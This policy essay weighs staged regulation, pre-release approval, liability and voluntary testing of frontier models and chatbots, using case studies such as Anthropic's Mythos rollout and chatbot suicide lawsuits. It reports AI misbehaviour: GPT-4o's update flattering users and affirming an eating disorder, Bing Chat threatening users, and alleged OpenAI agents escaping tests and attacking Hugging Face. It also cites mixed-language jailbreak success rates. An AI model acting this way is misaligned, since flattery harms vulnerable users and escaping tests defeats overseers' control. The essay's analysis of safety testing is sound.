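OpenAI makes a similar argument for "iterative deployment", releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from each one. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden leap to world-changing AI, and so treated early systems with great caution. It initially withheld GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, OpenAI's chief executive now considers those fears overblown and traces iterative deployment to that episode. The company now expects continuous progress, in which people learn to make the next system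 safe by using the current one. After two years of giving outsiders access to its models, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument because it earns money from releases. Its best recent example comes from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI says this reinforced the value of iterative deployment, but it learned the lesson before any public release. The example therefore supports a small first stage much better than a launch to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o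 update that way, and ChatGPT's users discovered its faults.

Under staged regulation, a company that uses iterative deployment to learn from its users would have to record what it learns, share it with others and act on it. But the first users would still bear the harm. Supporters can answer that a few weeks of testing before approval would also miss harms that develop slowly, so an approval rule would expose the same people to those harms without anyone tracking them.

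That answer is only partly satisfying, because slow harms do not produce incidents to report. Nobody files a report when a fourteen-year-old stops calling friends. Bommasani and colleagues accept that incident reports cannot replace randomized trials and large studies. To address Bernstein's worry about lost social skills, a staged law would have to give researchers access to usage data and make their findings a trigger for stricter rules. Good studies of children take years, and the rules would stay mild until the results arrived.

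### Thresholds set before the danger arrives

Under staged regulation, a dangerous ability that shows up in a test can trigger a stricter rule. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to break a system as evidence. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. Waiting for injuries would be absurd when the risk is catastrophic, and serious supporters of staged regulation do not propose it.

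Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, developed this idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has a certain capability must hold the model back until certain protections are in place. For example, if a model can break into well-defended computer networks without expert help, its developer must first have safeguards that reliably block such requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the weights. People who expect that ability next year can agree on the same commitment as people who expect it in 20 years, because developers have to do little until the ability appears.

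In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes six abilities that might deserve such commitments. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should put out an early version of their risk management and improve it, as they do with products, rather than wait for a perfect list. He wrote both pieces as a visiting scholar at Carnegie. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he now works at Anthropic on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of such commitments, so he has a stake in their reputation.

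In September 2024, Karnofsky wrote that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. Nineteen months later, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. A legislature needs roughly that long to pass one contested law, which is a good reason to pass the triggers early.

But a company can also explain a trigger away once it has been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what commitments people would have written in 2020. They might well have promised a pause if AI showed what looked like deception, or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done such things, or nearly done them, so companies should pause. These triggers may have been too vague to justify stopping an industry, but a company could say the same of any trigger that became inconvenient.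 Writing triggers into a statute helps because the company cannot quietly revise them.

A capability trigger also works only if someone tests for the capability before outsiders get access to the model. Staged regulation of frontier models must therefore require testing before release. This differs from approval because developers don't need permission to release a model that stays below the threshold.

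### Anthropic's Mythos, stage by stage

Anthropic's staged release of its Mythos models in 2026 shows what a developer can learn by opening access gradually.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the first stage on April 7. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical systems, so that they could find flaws in their own software. It wanted to give defenders a head start and learn how they should work with such a model, and it promised to publish what it could within 90 days. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model, so it could study the dangerous abilities among trusted users and the safeguards among ordinary ones.

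The first results came on May 22. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The company had also used Mythos on open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had found in this software and rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to deserve the rating.

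The more useful lesson was that software maintainers could not fix flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them. The company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had so far patched 75, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. An agency that only tested the model's abilities in a laboratory would not have discovered this problem.

Anthropic designed the next stage around this problem. On June 2 it extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a shift in the company's support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repairs to users. It also says general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer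 had "yet to develop".

One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, to the public. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic admitted that it had made these safeguards broader than it would like so that it could release the model quickly and safely. They diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, for example. Anthropic meant to use this stage to learn where they could be narrower. It began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and for harmless requests that its filters had caught.

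Within two days, Anthropic apologized for making some of the safeguards invisible to users. It had done so because it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and ship them sooner, but it called this "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog on June 11. Fable 5 returned to the public after an interruption that the US government had ordered. In October, Anthropic replaced its single restricted program for security specialists with three levels of access.

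This worked fairly well as staged release, because each stage changed the next. The week between June 2 and June 9 is harder to defend. The launch announcement reports months of work on the safeguards, but it does not explain how safeguards that the company had yet to develop became "robust enough" in seven days. Anthropic may have finished its tests in those days, or may not have wanted to reveal a launch early. Under a staged law, the conditions for public release would have been known in April, and somebody outside Anthropic would have decided whether the company had met them.

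### Who controls the evidence

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds details and in effect asks readers to trust it. He finds the low number of patches odd and disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic replies, in effect, that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also lets the company decide which results the public sees.

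Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) turn this into a general objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. If legislators demand strong evidence before they act, and companies hold most of the evidence, the companies can delay regulation by not sharing it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later read what they wrote.

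They also compare some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy to the tobacco and oil industries' past demands for more research. Among the work they criticize is a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others, which argued that highly committal policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17 had business ties that the article did not disclose. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later helped lead or advise the California report.

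The comparison with tobacco is a little unfair to the California report, which uses the same history as a warning and recommends outside verification. But a legislature could still pass the disclosure rules, announce that it was gathering evidence and never take the second step.

Casper and colleagues supply much of the reply themselves by distinguishing "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. They write that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union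 had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025 and the United States one, a government AI institute. State laws on frontier models have since added several.

Most of the early duties in the California report are on that list, so the two sides agree on the first steps. These duties are meant to end the companies' control over the evidence. A company that must report incidents can no longer decide alone which ones the public hears about, and an auditor can check its account against the records. Bommasani and colleagues would also give legal protection to outside researchers who test chatbots for dangers, because many companies' terms of service let them ban people for such testing.

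A company could still file incomplete reports in the hope of never triggering stricter rules. The law should therefore treat a lack of reported incidents as a reason to investigate. If a company reports no incidents in a year for a chatbot with 50 million users, an auditor should find out whether it looked for any. The government can also set audit deadlines that apply even if no one has reported anything.

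### How far the rules should go

Supporters differ most over the last step. Karnofsky's commitments would hold back a dangerous model, but they began as promises companies make to themselves. OpenAI treats access limits mainly as its own decision, although its *AI progress and recommendations* also calls for public oversight "commensurate with capabilities". Bommasani and colleagues mainly recommend disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, but one of their examples of successful regulation is the American pesticide system, which generally requires manufacturers to register a product before selling it.

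Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree most sharply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, like earlier technologies, and that rules based on predictions of its risks suit it badly. They do not believe that anyone can give a meaningful probability for an AI catastrophe, and they think the state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. They prefer "resilience", or preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. They support incident reports, whistleblower protection and research on risks because these would help whatever happens. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience matters for diffuse social harms as well as catastrophes.

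They would stop well short of licensing. They argue that criminals can ignore a license while honest competitors drop out, and that a society that relies on a few approved models will suffer badly if one of them fails. They also expect AI that finds software flaws to help defenders more than attackers.

Project Glasswing only partly supports that last claim. Defenders found thousands of flaws first, but Anthropic had given them Mythos Preview months before the public, and repairs still lagged far behind. If everyone had received the model in April, attackers could have searched the same unpatched software, so resilience depended on restricting access. The objection to licensing is more persuasive for ordinary chatbots, where a mistake rarely threatens a whole society. Even there, it is a stronger argument against requiring permission in advance than against recalling a product after an auditor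 has confirmed that it hurts people.

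## The case for liability and voluntary testing without approval

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering whether advanced AI models should have to be "proven safe" before release, like a drug. The White House soon softened his statement. Several writers, most of them at free-market think tanks, responded to such proposals by arguing that the government should not have the power to require proof of safety before release. They had models like Claude Mythos in mind more than companion apps. They would keep testing voluntary and let courts make companies pay for the harm they do.

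### Harm from withheld products

In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, Neil Chilson argues that the FDA is too cautious because the public blames it when a drug hurts people, while nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. He writes that the FDA approved propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. He cites expert estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays.

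The essay doesn't name the experts or explain their method. Such estimates normally multiply the number of patients who would have taken the drug by the fall in deaths seen in trials, and then by the length of the delay. The number of patients is partly a guess about how fast doctors would have adopted a new treatment. American doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, so they could already prescribe propranolol during the ten years before its second approval. A full count would also subtract the people whom the same caution protected from bad drugs. The FDA does have an incentive to be slow, but the death toll is much less certain than the essay suggests.

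The comparison with drugs is weak for most chatbot releases. A heart patient without a beta blocker in 1966 may have had nothing as good to take, while someone who waits a month for the next ChatGPT still has the current one. The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. But the figure for drugs starts at discovery, so it includes years of laboratory work and trials as well as the FDA's review.

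The argument against delaying releases is stronger when a new version fixes a dangerous flaw. OpenAI's October 2025 update made ChatGPT much better at conversations about mental health, and delaying it by a month could have caused harm that nobody would have counted.

### Costs and competition

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues that start-ups could not afford an approval process, while OpenAI and Anthropic could. He recalls that Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023, and quotes the economist Harold Demsetz as saying that utilities had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition." Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a follow-up in Chilson's newsletter, reports that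 David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering."

Lyons gives no figure for the costs, which would depend heavily on the rule. Anthropic's proposal exempts small developers. The objection is more serious against the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which exempts nobody. A two-person companion app would need an independent evaluation just as ChatGPT would, although its fee would be lower.

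Large companies can also shape rules that involve no approval. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's 2026 proposal described the preemption of state law by federal law in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the scheme would depend on. Lawsuits also favor big companies because they can pay lawyers for years, which Lyons does not consider.

### Approval as a political weapon

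In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, Castro argues that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission. He asks how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone if the government could have held up all the company's new models. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, adds that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might serve the public at first but later restrict speech. A May 2026 Cato Institute article raised the same fear, according to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch Over Speech and Innovation* (2026).

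In June the government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), another Cato piece, criticizes officials for publishing neither a standard that the model had failed nor an expert evaluation. Londoño still opposes an FDA for AI, but he concedes that a formal process would at least have provided due process, some predictability and oversight by Congress. He asks Congress for a statute, as does the follow-up in Chilson's newsletter.

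That concession weakens the argument considerably. The government blocked Fable 5 without an approval law, so officials who want to punish a company can do so even if Congress never passes one. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal could constrain them more than current law does, but only if it also limited their other tools. If Congress left export controls and supply-chain designations as they are, an approval law would just give officials another way to punish companies.

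Lawsuits can also be political, since most state attorneys general are elected. But an attorney general has to persuade a judge, and the product usually stays on sale during the case.

### What a certificate would promise

Lyons argues, much as Carpenter and Ezell do, that a language model's dangers are harder to estimate than a drug's. He adds that developers cannot even stop their models from inventing facts. He concludes that a certificate of safety would offer at most "a false sense of security."

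He is right about a certificate that simply declares a chatbot safe, but a regulator could certify something narrower, such as that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in fewer than one in a thousand simulated conversations. Users could understand that this doesn't guarantee safety, just as most drivers understand that a car that has passed inspection can still crash.

False assurance would matter more if a certificate had legal effects. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers who opt into private certification from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. If a certificate were mistaken, victims could lose their claim. Voluntary tests can also give false assurance. According to Londoño, Anthropic said that officials had tested its model and assured the company it was safe before the government imposed the export controls.

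### Two or three weeks of voluntary testing

A government can learn from a test without issuing a certificate. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, propose a short testing period that would work as follows:

1. A developer whose model has materially new abilities gives it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models under voluntary agreements, two or three weeks before general release.
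2. If CAISI's evaluations show that the model would expose important systems to attack, it tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
3. CISA's director decides whether a significant incident is likely to occur imminently, which is the condition for using certain emergency powers under existing law.
4. If so, CISA draws on its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help governments and businesses find weaknesses and protect their networks.

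CAISI could not refuse a release, and Ball and Frazier doubt that the president alone could give it that power. The most likely legal basis is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct contracts needed for national defense and collect information about industry. Forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting fits neither power well.

Supporters of voluntary testing think companies would agree to it because no company wants to have skipped a federal test just before a wave of cyberattacks. They also tell companies that a voluntary system is the most likely to prevent a mandatory one. The voluntary system therefore relies partly on the threat of an approval regime that its supporters oppose.

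Lyons thinks even that threat is unnecessary, because Anthropic itself found the danger in Mythos and held the model back. But that was one company's decision, and OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities. Under a voluntary system, one careless company could expose the public to the danger even if the others held their models back.

Three weeks may also be too short, since the maintainers of open-source software fell far behind on repairs in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. Funding is also limited. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to at most $20 million, and more money alone might not give it the authority it needs, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The plan also does nothing about social risks. Although CISA can help a hospital secure its network, no agency has a fund to help teenagers whose chatbot encourages their delusions.

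In June, Ball himself argued that the administration's new testing program had quietly become an involuntary approval regime, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary, but It Doesn't Look That Way*. He now wanted government-certified auditors to check each company against its own published safety framework. The Cato Institute similarly worries that voluntary standards can become mandatory in effect once government contracts or courts' liability decisions depend on them.

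### Permission to publish

Congress could supply the authority that the president lacks, but the First Amendment binds Congress too. A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops expression in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The standard associated with that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

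Castro considers AI models more like publications than drugs. He notes that the law punishes fraud and defamation after publication, and that even the narrow rule requiring former national security officials to submit their books for review before publication has caused years of disputes.

The fullest reply comes from Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*. Both work at organizations that worry about catastrophic AI, and they want approval rules that would survive in court. They classify a licensing scheme as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts will accept if it has four safeguards:

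- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The Future of Life Institute's draft does badly on this list because it has no deadline and no appeal. The fourth safeguard is awkward for any approval law, because approval is meant to make the company prove its case. A legislature could probably require the company to supply the tests and the agency to defend a refusal, but it is less clear that the agency could refuse a chatbot just because the evidence was thin.

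A scheme that regulates only things like the time and place of speech, regardless of its content, does not need the safeguards. If a rule depends on content, the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher expect approval of AI models to involve both kinds of rule. On biological weapons, they rely on a 2010 case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training for designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent.

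Companion chatbots are a harder case because an evaluator who marks down a conversation for flattery is judging content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies did not prove that the games caused harm. A rule against coaching a child in suicide would have a good chance in court, but a rule against emotional dependence would need much better evidence than legislators have now, especially if it also covered adults.

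### Speech or product

All this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech, which courts have not settled. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect output as the amplified speech of the person using the chatbot. They think the model's weights are probably unprotected, because weights are instructions to a machine.

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had held sexualized conversations with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined at that early stage to rule that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design. As a trial judge's decision, the ruling does not bind other courts, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it. eWEEK's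 *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* nonetheless presents the ruling as having established that chatbot apps can be products.

OpenAI is now contesting the point in the same state, where it has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Other rulings have been narrower. For example, a federal court let a family's suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a related one in state court, according to The Answer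 San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

If courts gave chatbot output the full protection that newspapers have, they would weaken approval laws and also many of the lawsuits that opponents of approval would rely on instead. The law treats a penalty after publication more leniently than a ban before it, so Castro can consistently oppose the ban and accept the penalty. But his examples, such as fraud, defamation and incitement, are narrow, and a chatbot that gently agrees with a suicidal teenager may fit none of them.

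### The lawsuits so far

Lyons expects lawsuits to hold companies accountable and to show, case by case, which designs hurt people. Industry standards could then develop from the results.

The Character.AI cases produced little such information. A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with the company, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as CNN's Clare Duffy reported. The terms were not public, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Engineers at other companies can therefore learn almost nothing from the settlements about which features to avoid.

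In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT caused their teenage son Adam's suicide. Their claims include negligence and strict liability for a defective design, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. In February 2026, a judge in the same court coordinated 12 wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

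There were 33 coordinated cases by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported the same day that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more attorneys general on October 14. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. That choice is shrewd because a court can decide whether a company misled parents without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's suit to be a model for other plaintiffs and to show legislators what they might prohibit.

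California's suit of November 16 concerns the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. The case is only weeks old, and these are still allegations. If they are true, a company can frustrate an investigation even by a state with subpoena power, and a grieving family has far fewer resources.

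### Deterrence and compensation

Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 and settled 15 months later. ChatGPT changes so often that a verdict will usually concern a version that nobody uses any more. But lawsuits can deter companies before a verdict. Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended chats in November 2025, while the suits were pending. Legislators were also threatening bans, so the lawsuits were only part of the reason.

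Courts can occasionally act fast. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The company had suspended his account the day before, and a San Francisco judge quickly ordered it to keep the account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her lawyer said OpenAI had refused to act for months. Such an order can protect someone who knows she is in danger, but most people whom a chatbot is slowly harming do not know it.

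Compensation has the same gap. A family with a transcript and a lawyer may recover something, even if they live abroad. One of the October plaintiffs is the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. But a girl who has fewer friends at seventeen because of a companion app will probably never sue, since she cannot show what her life would have been like without it. Civil penalties in the states' cases generally go to governments, not users.

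Supporters of liability also disagree about how much they want. The law professor John McGinnis opposes strict liability for AI because courts cannot see all the benefits it might discourage, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to prove that the company was careless, and the company holds most of the evidence.

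### Losses larger than the company

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose only $50 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000. It would save money by not buying a $5 million safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth 20 times its price to society.

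OpenAI could pay damages for many wrongful deaths, but the maker of a small companion app might go bankrupt over one, and no AI company could pay for a pandemic. Liability therefore deters small companies least, which is a problem for people who oppose approval because it would keep those companies out.

Legislators could require developers to carry insurance. An insurer facing a large risk would want to examine the chatbot first and might refuse to cover it, in which case the developer could not release it. Opponents of government approval may well prefer to leave that decision to a private business with its own money at stake, but the developer would still need the insurer's permission.

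## Whether independent tests before release can find the harms

An agency that approves chatbots and an insurer that covers them would both depend on tests. Supporters of staged regulation doubt, partly on arithmetic grounds, that tests before release can find enough of the harms to justify the wait.

### How many conversations a tester needs

Suppose a chatbot fails badly, say by encouraging a suicide plan, in one conversation out of N. A tester draws conversations at random from the kind that real users will have. Each conversation has no such failure with probability 1 − 1/N, so the probability that n conversations have none is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. The tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when that probability falls to 5%, which takes about 3N conversations (the "rule of three" in statistics).

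| How often the chatbot fails | Test conversations needed | Weekly failures among a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |

A billion conversations a week is realistic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, so two conversations each would add up to a billion.

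Finding no failures in a test is less reassuring than it seems. If a tester checks 300,000 random conversations and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000, which could still mean almost 10,000 failures a week. If they find one failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 12 million to 1 in 54,000.

Someone also has to grade the conversations. Reading 300,000 of them at three minutes each would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work, so in practice another AI model does most of the grading. False alarms are a minor problem, because even if the model wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, a person can sort the 300 false alarms from the three or so real failures in two days. Missed failures are more serious. If the model misses a third of them, the test needs 450,000 conversations, and if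 it cannot detect a certain kind of failure at all, adding more conversations will not help.

### Looking where failures are likely

Sensible testers concentrate on the users most at risk. Suppose that all the failures happen to users in severe distress, who account for one conversation in 1,000. An overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is then 1 in 100 among these users, so 300 simulated conversations with distressed people are about as likely to reveal a failure as 300,000 random ones. This answers much of the objection that failures are too rare for tests to find, at least for harms that somebody has thought of.

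Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, wants evaluators to test for more specific uses. She notes that drug regulators judge a medicine for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. By that standard, an evaluator would test ChatGPT separately as a homework helper and as a confidant for someone in a crisis.

But testers can miss harms if they don't know where to look. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which attacks on safeguards succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% when the attacker mixed languages. An evaluator who worked only in English would have missed most of the problem. Bilingual teenagers often mix languages too. However, the experiment measured deliberate attacks, so their ordinary messages might not weaken the safeguards as much.

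Targeted tests also do not show how many people a fault will affect. A failure rate of 1 in 100 among distressed users is a minor problem for a recipe assistant but a major one for a companion app, and only the company knows how many of its users are in distress. Testers also have to stop looking for jailbreaks at some point, so they can miss some. Testing before Claude Fable 5's launch found no universal jailbreak, but a jailbreak was discovered afterwards.

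### What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented failure of testing before release, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, had little to do with sample size. OpenAI published an account of how the update got through.

The problem began in training, when developers improve a chat model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

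The automated tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good. So did the live trial, in which OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers sensed a problem, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and was researching emotional reliance, but that research had not yet reached the people deciding on launches.

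The live trial was a particularly poor check for flattery. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to help decide whether the update was good. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, it would score well.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and users soon complained. The new version praised people's bad ideas and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days before it stepped in. Restoring the previous version took about 24 hours, and the whole episode lasted about five days.

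Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It planned an extra trial with volunteers before some launches and promised to give more weight to what its hands-on testers noticed. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Supporters of approval can argue that experts voiced unease before the launch, but people at a company that wanted to ship overruled them. An outside evaluator would have had no reason to favor the users' ratings over the experts' unease. Supporters of staged regulation can reply that an outside evaluator in April 2025 would probably have run much the same tests and got the same good results, while real users exposed the fault in a weekend. They can add that no official had to order the withdrawal.

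The case for approval is stronger here than the failed tests suggest, because this fault was foreseeable. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy. An evaluator who wrote a test for each item in it would probably have caught the problem, and since the fault affected ordinary conversations, a few hundred of them might have been enough. But an evaluator who had only the experts' impression that the model "felt slightly off" could hardly have refused a certificate. Mark and Scher expect American courts to make the government justify a refusal, and that impression would be a weak justification.

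### Long conversations and simulated patients

OpenAI's users noticed the flattery quickly because it appeared in everyday chats. Other faults develop only over many turns. Suhas and colleagues cite a test of 27 models in 50,000 adversarial medical conversations, in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 as the conversations went on. An evaluator who asked each model only one question would have recorded a score close to 9.5.

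Long tests take more work, though. If each of the 300,000 conversations in the earlier example ran to 50 turns, the model would have to write 15 million replies, and the judge would have to read every conversation in full.

Evaluators therefore use software to play the user. In one such study, which Suhas and colleagues consider the strongest evidence on vulnerable users, simulated people with mental health problems talked to popular character-based chatbots. After 34.4% of the interactions, the simulated person scored worse on standard psychiatric questionnaires. A program answered those questionnaires, so the result depends on how well the program predicts what a depressed person would feel. Such a test is probably more useful for comparing two chatbots than for estimating how many users either one harms.

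Conversations with simulated patients can also sound realistic but lack important parts of therapy. The same research group found that real and artificial therapy sessions had almost identical readability scores, 89.2 and 88.1, but differed significantly in how therapists monitored the patient's distress, which is central to the treatment.

The Future of Life Institute's draft law requires simulated minors, which raise the same difficulty. A model told to write like a fourteen-year-old may spell too well, or mention self-harm in the first message when a real teenager might take weeks to hint at it. Evaluators could compare the simulations with real teenagers' conversations, but these are among the most sensitive records a chatbot company holds, so using them would require legal access and strict privacy rules.

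Grading chatbots' answers is less of a problem, at least for conversations about suicide and other crises. When licensed clinicians graded answers for the VERA-MH benchmark, their agreement with one another was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. An AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. A regulator could build a usable test with agreement at about this level, provided that experts agreed on what makes a good answer.

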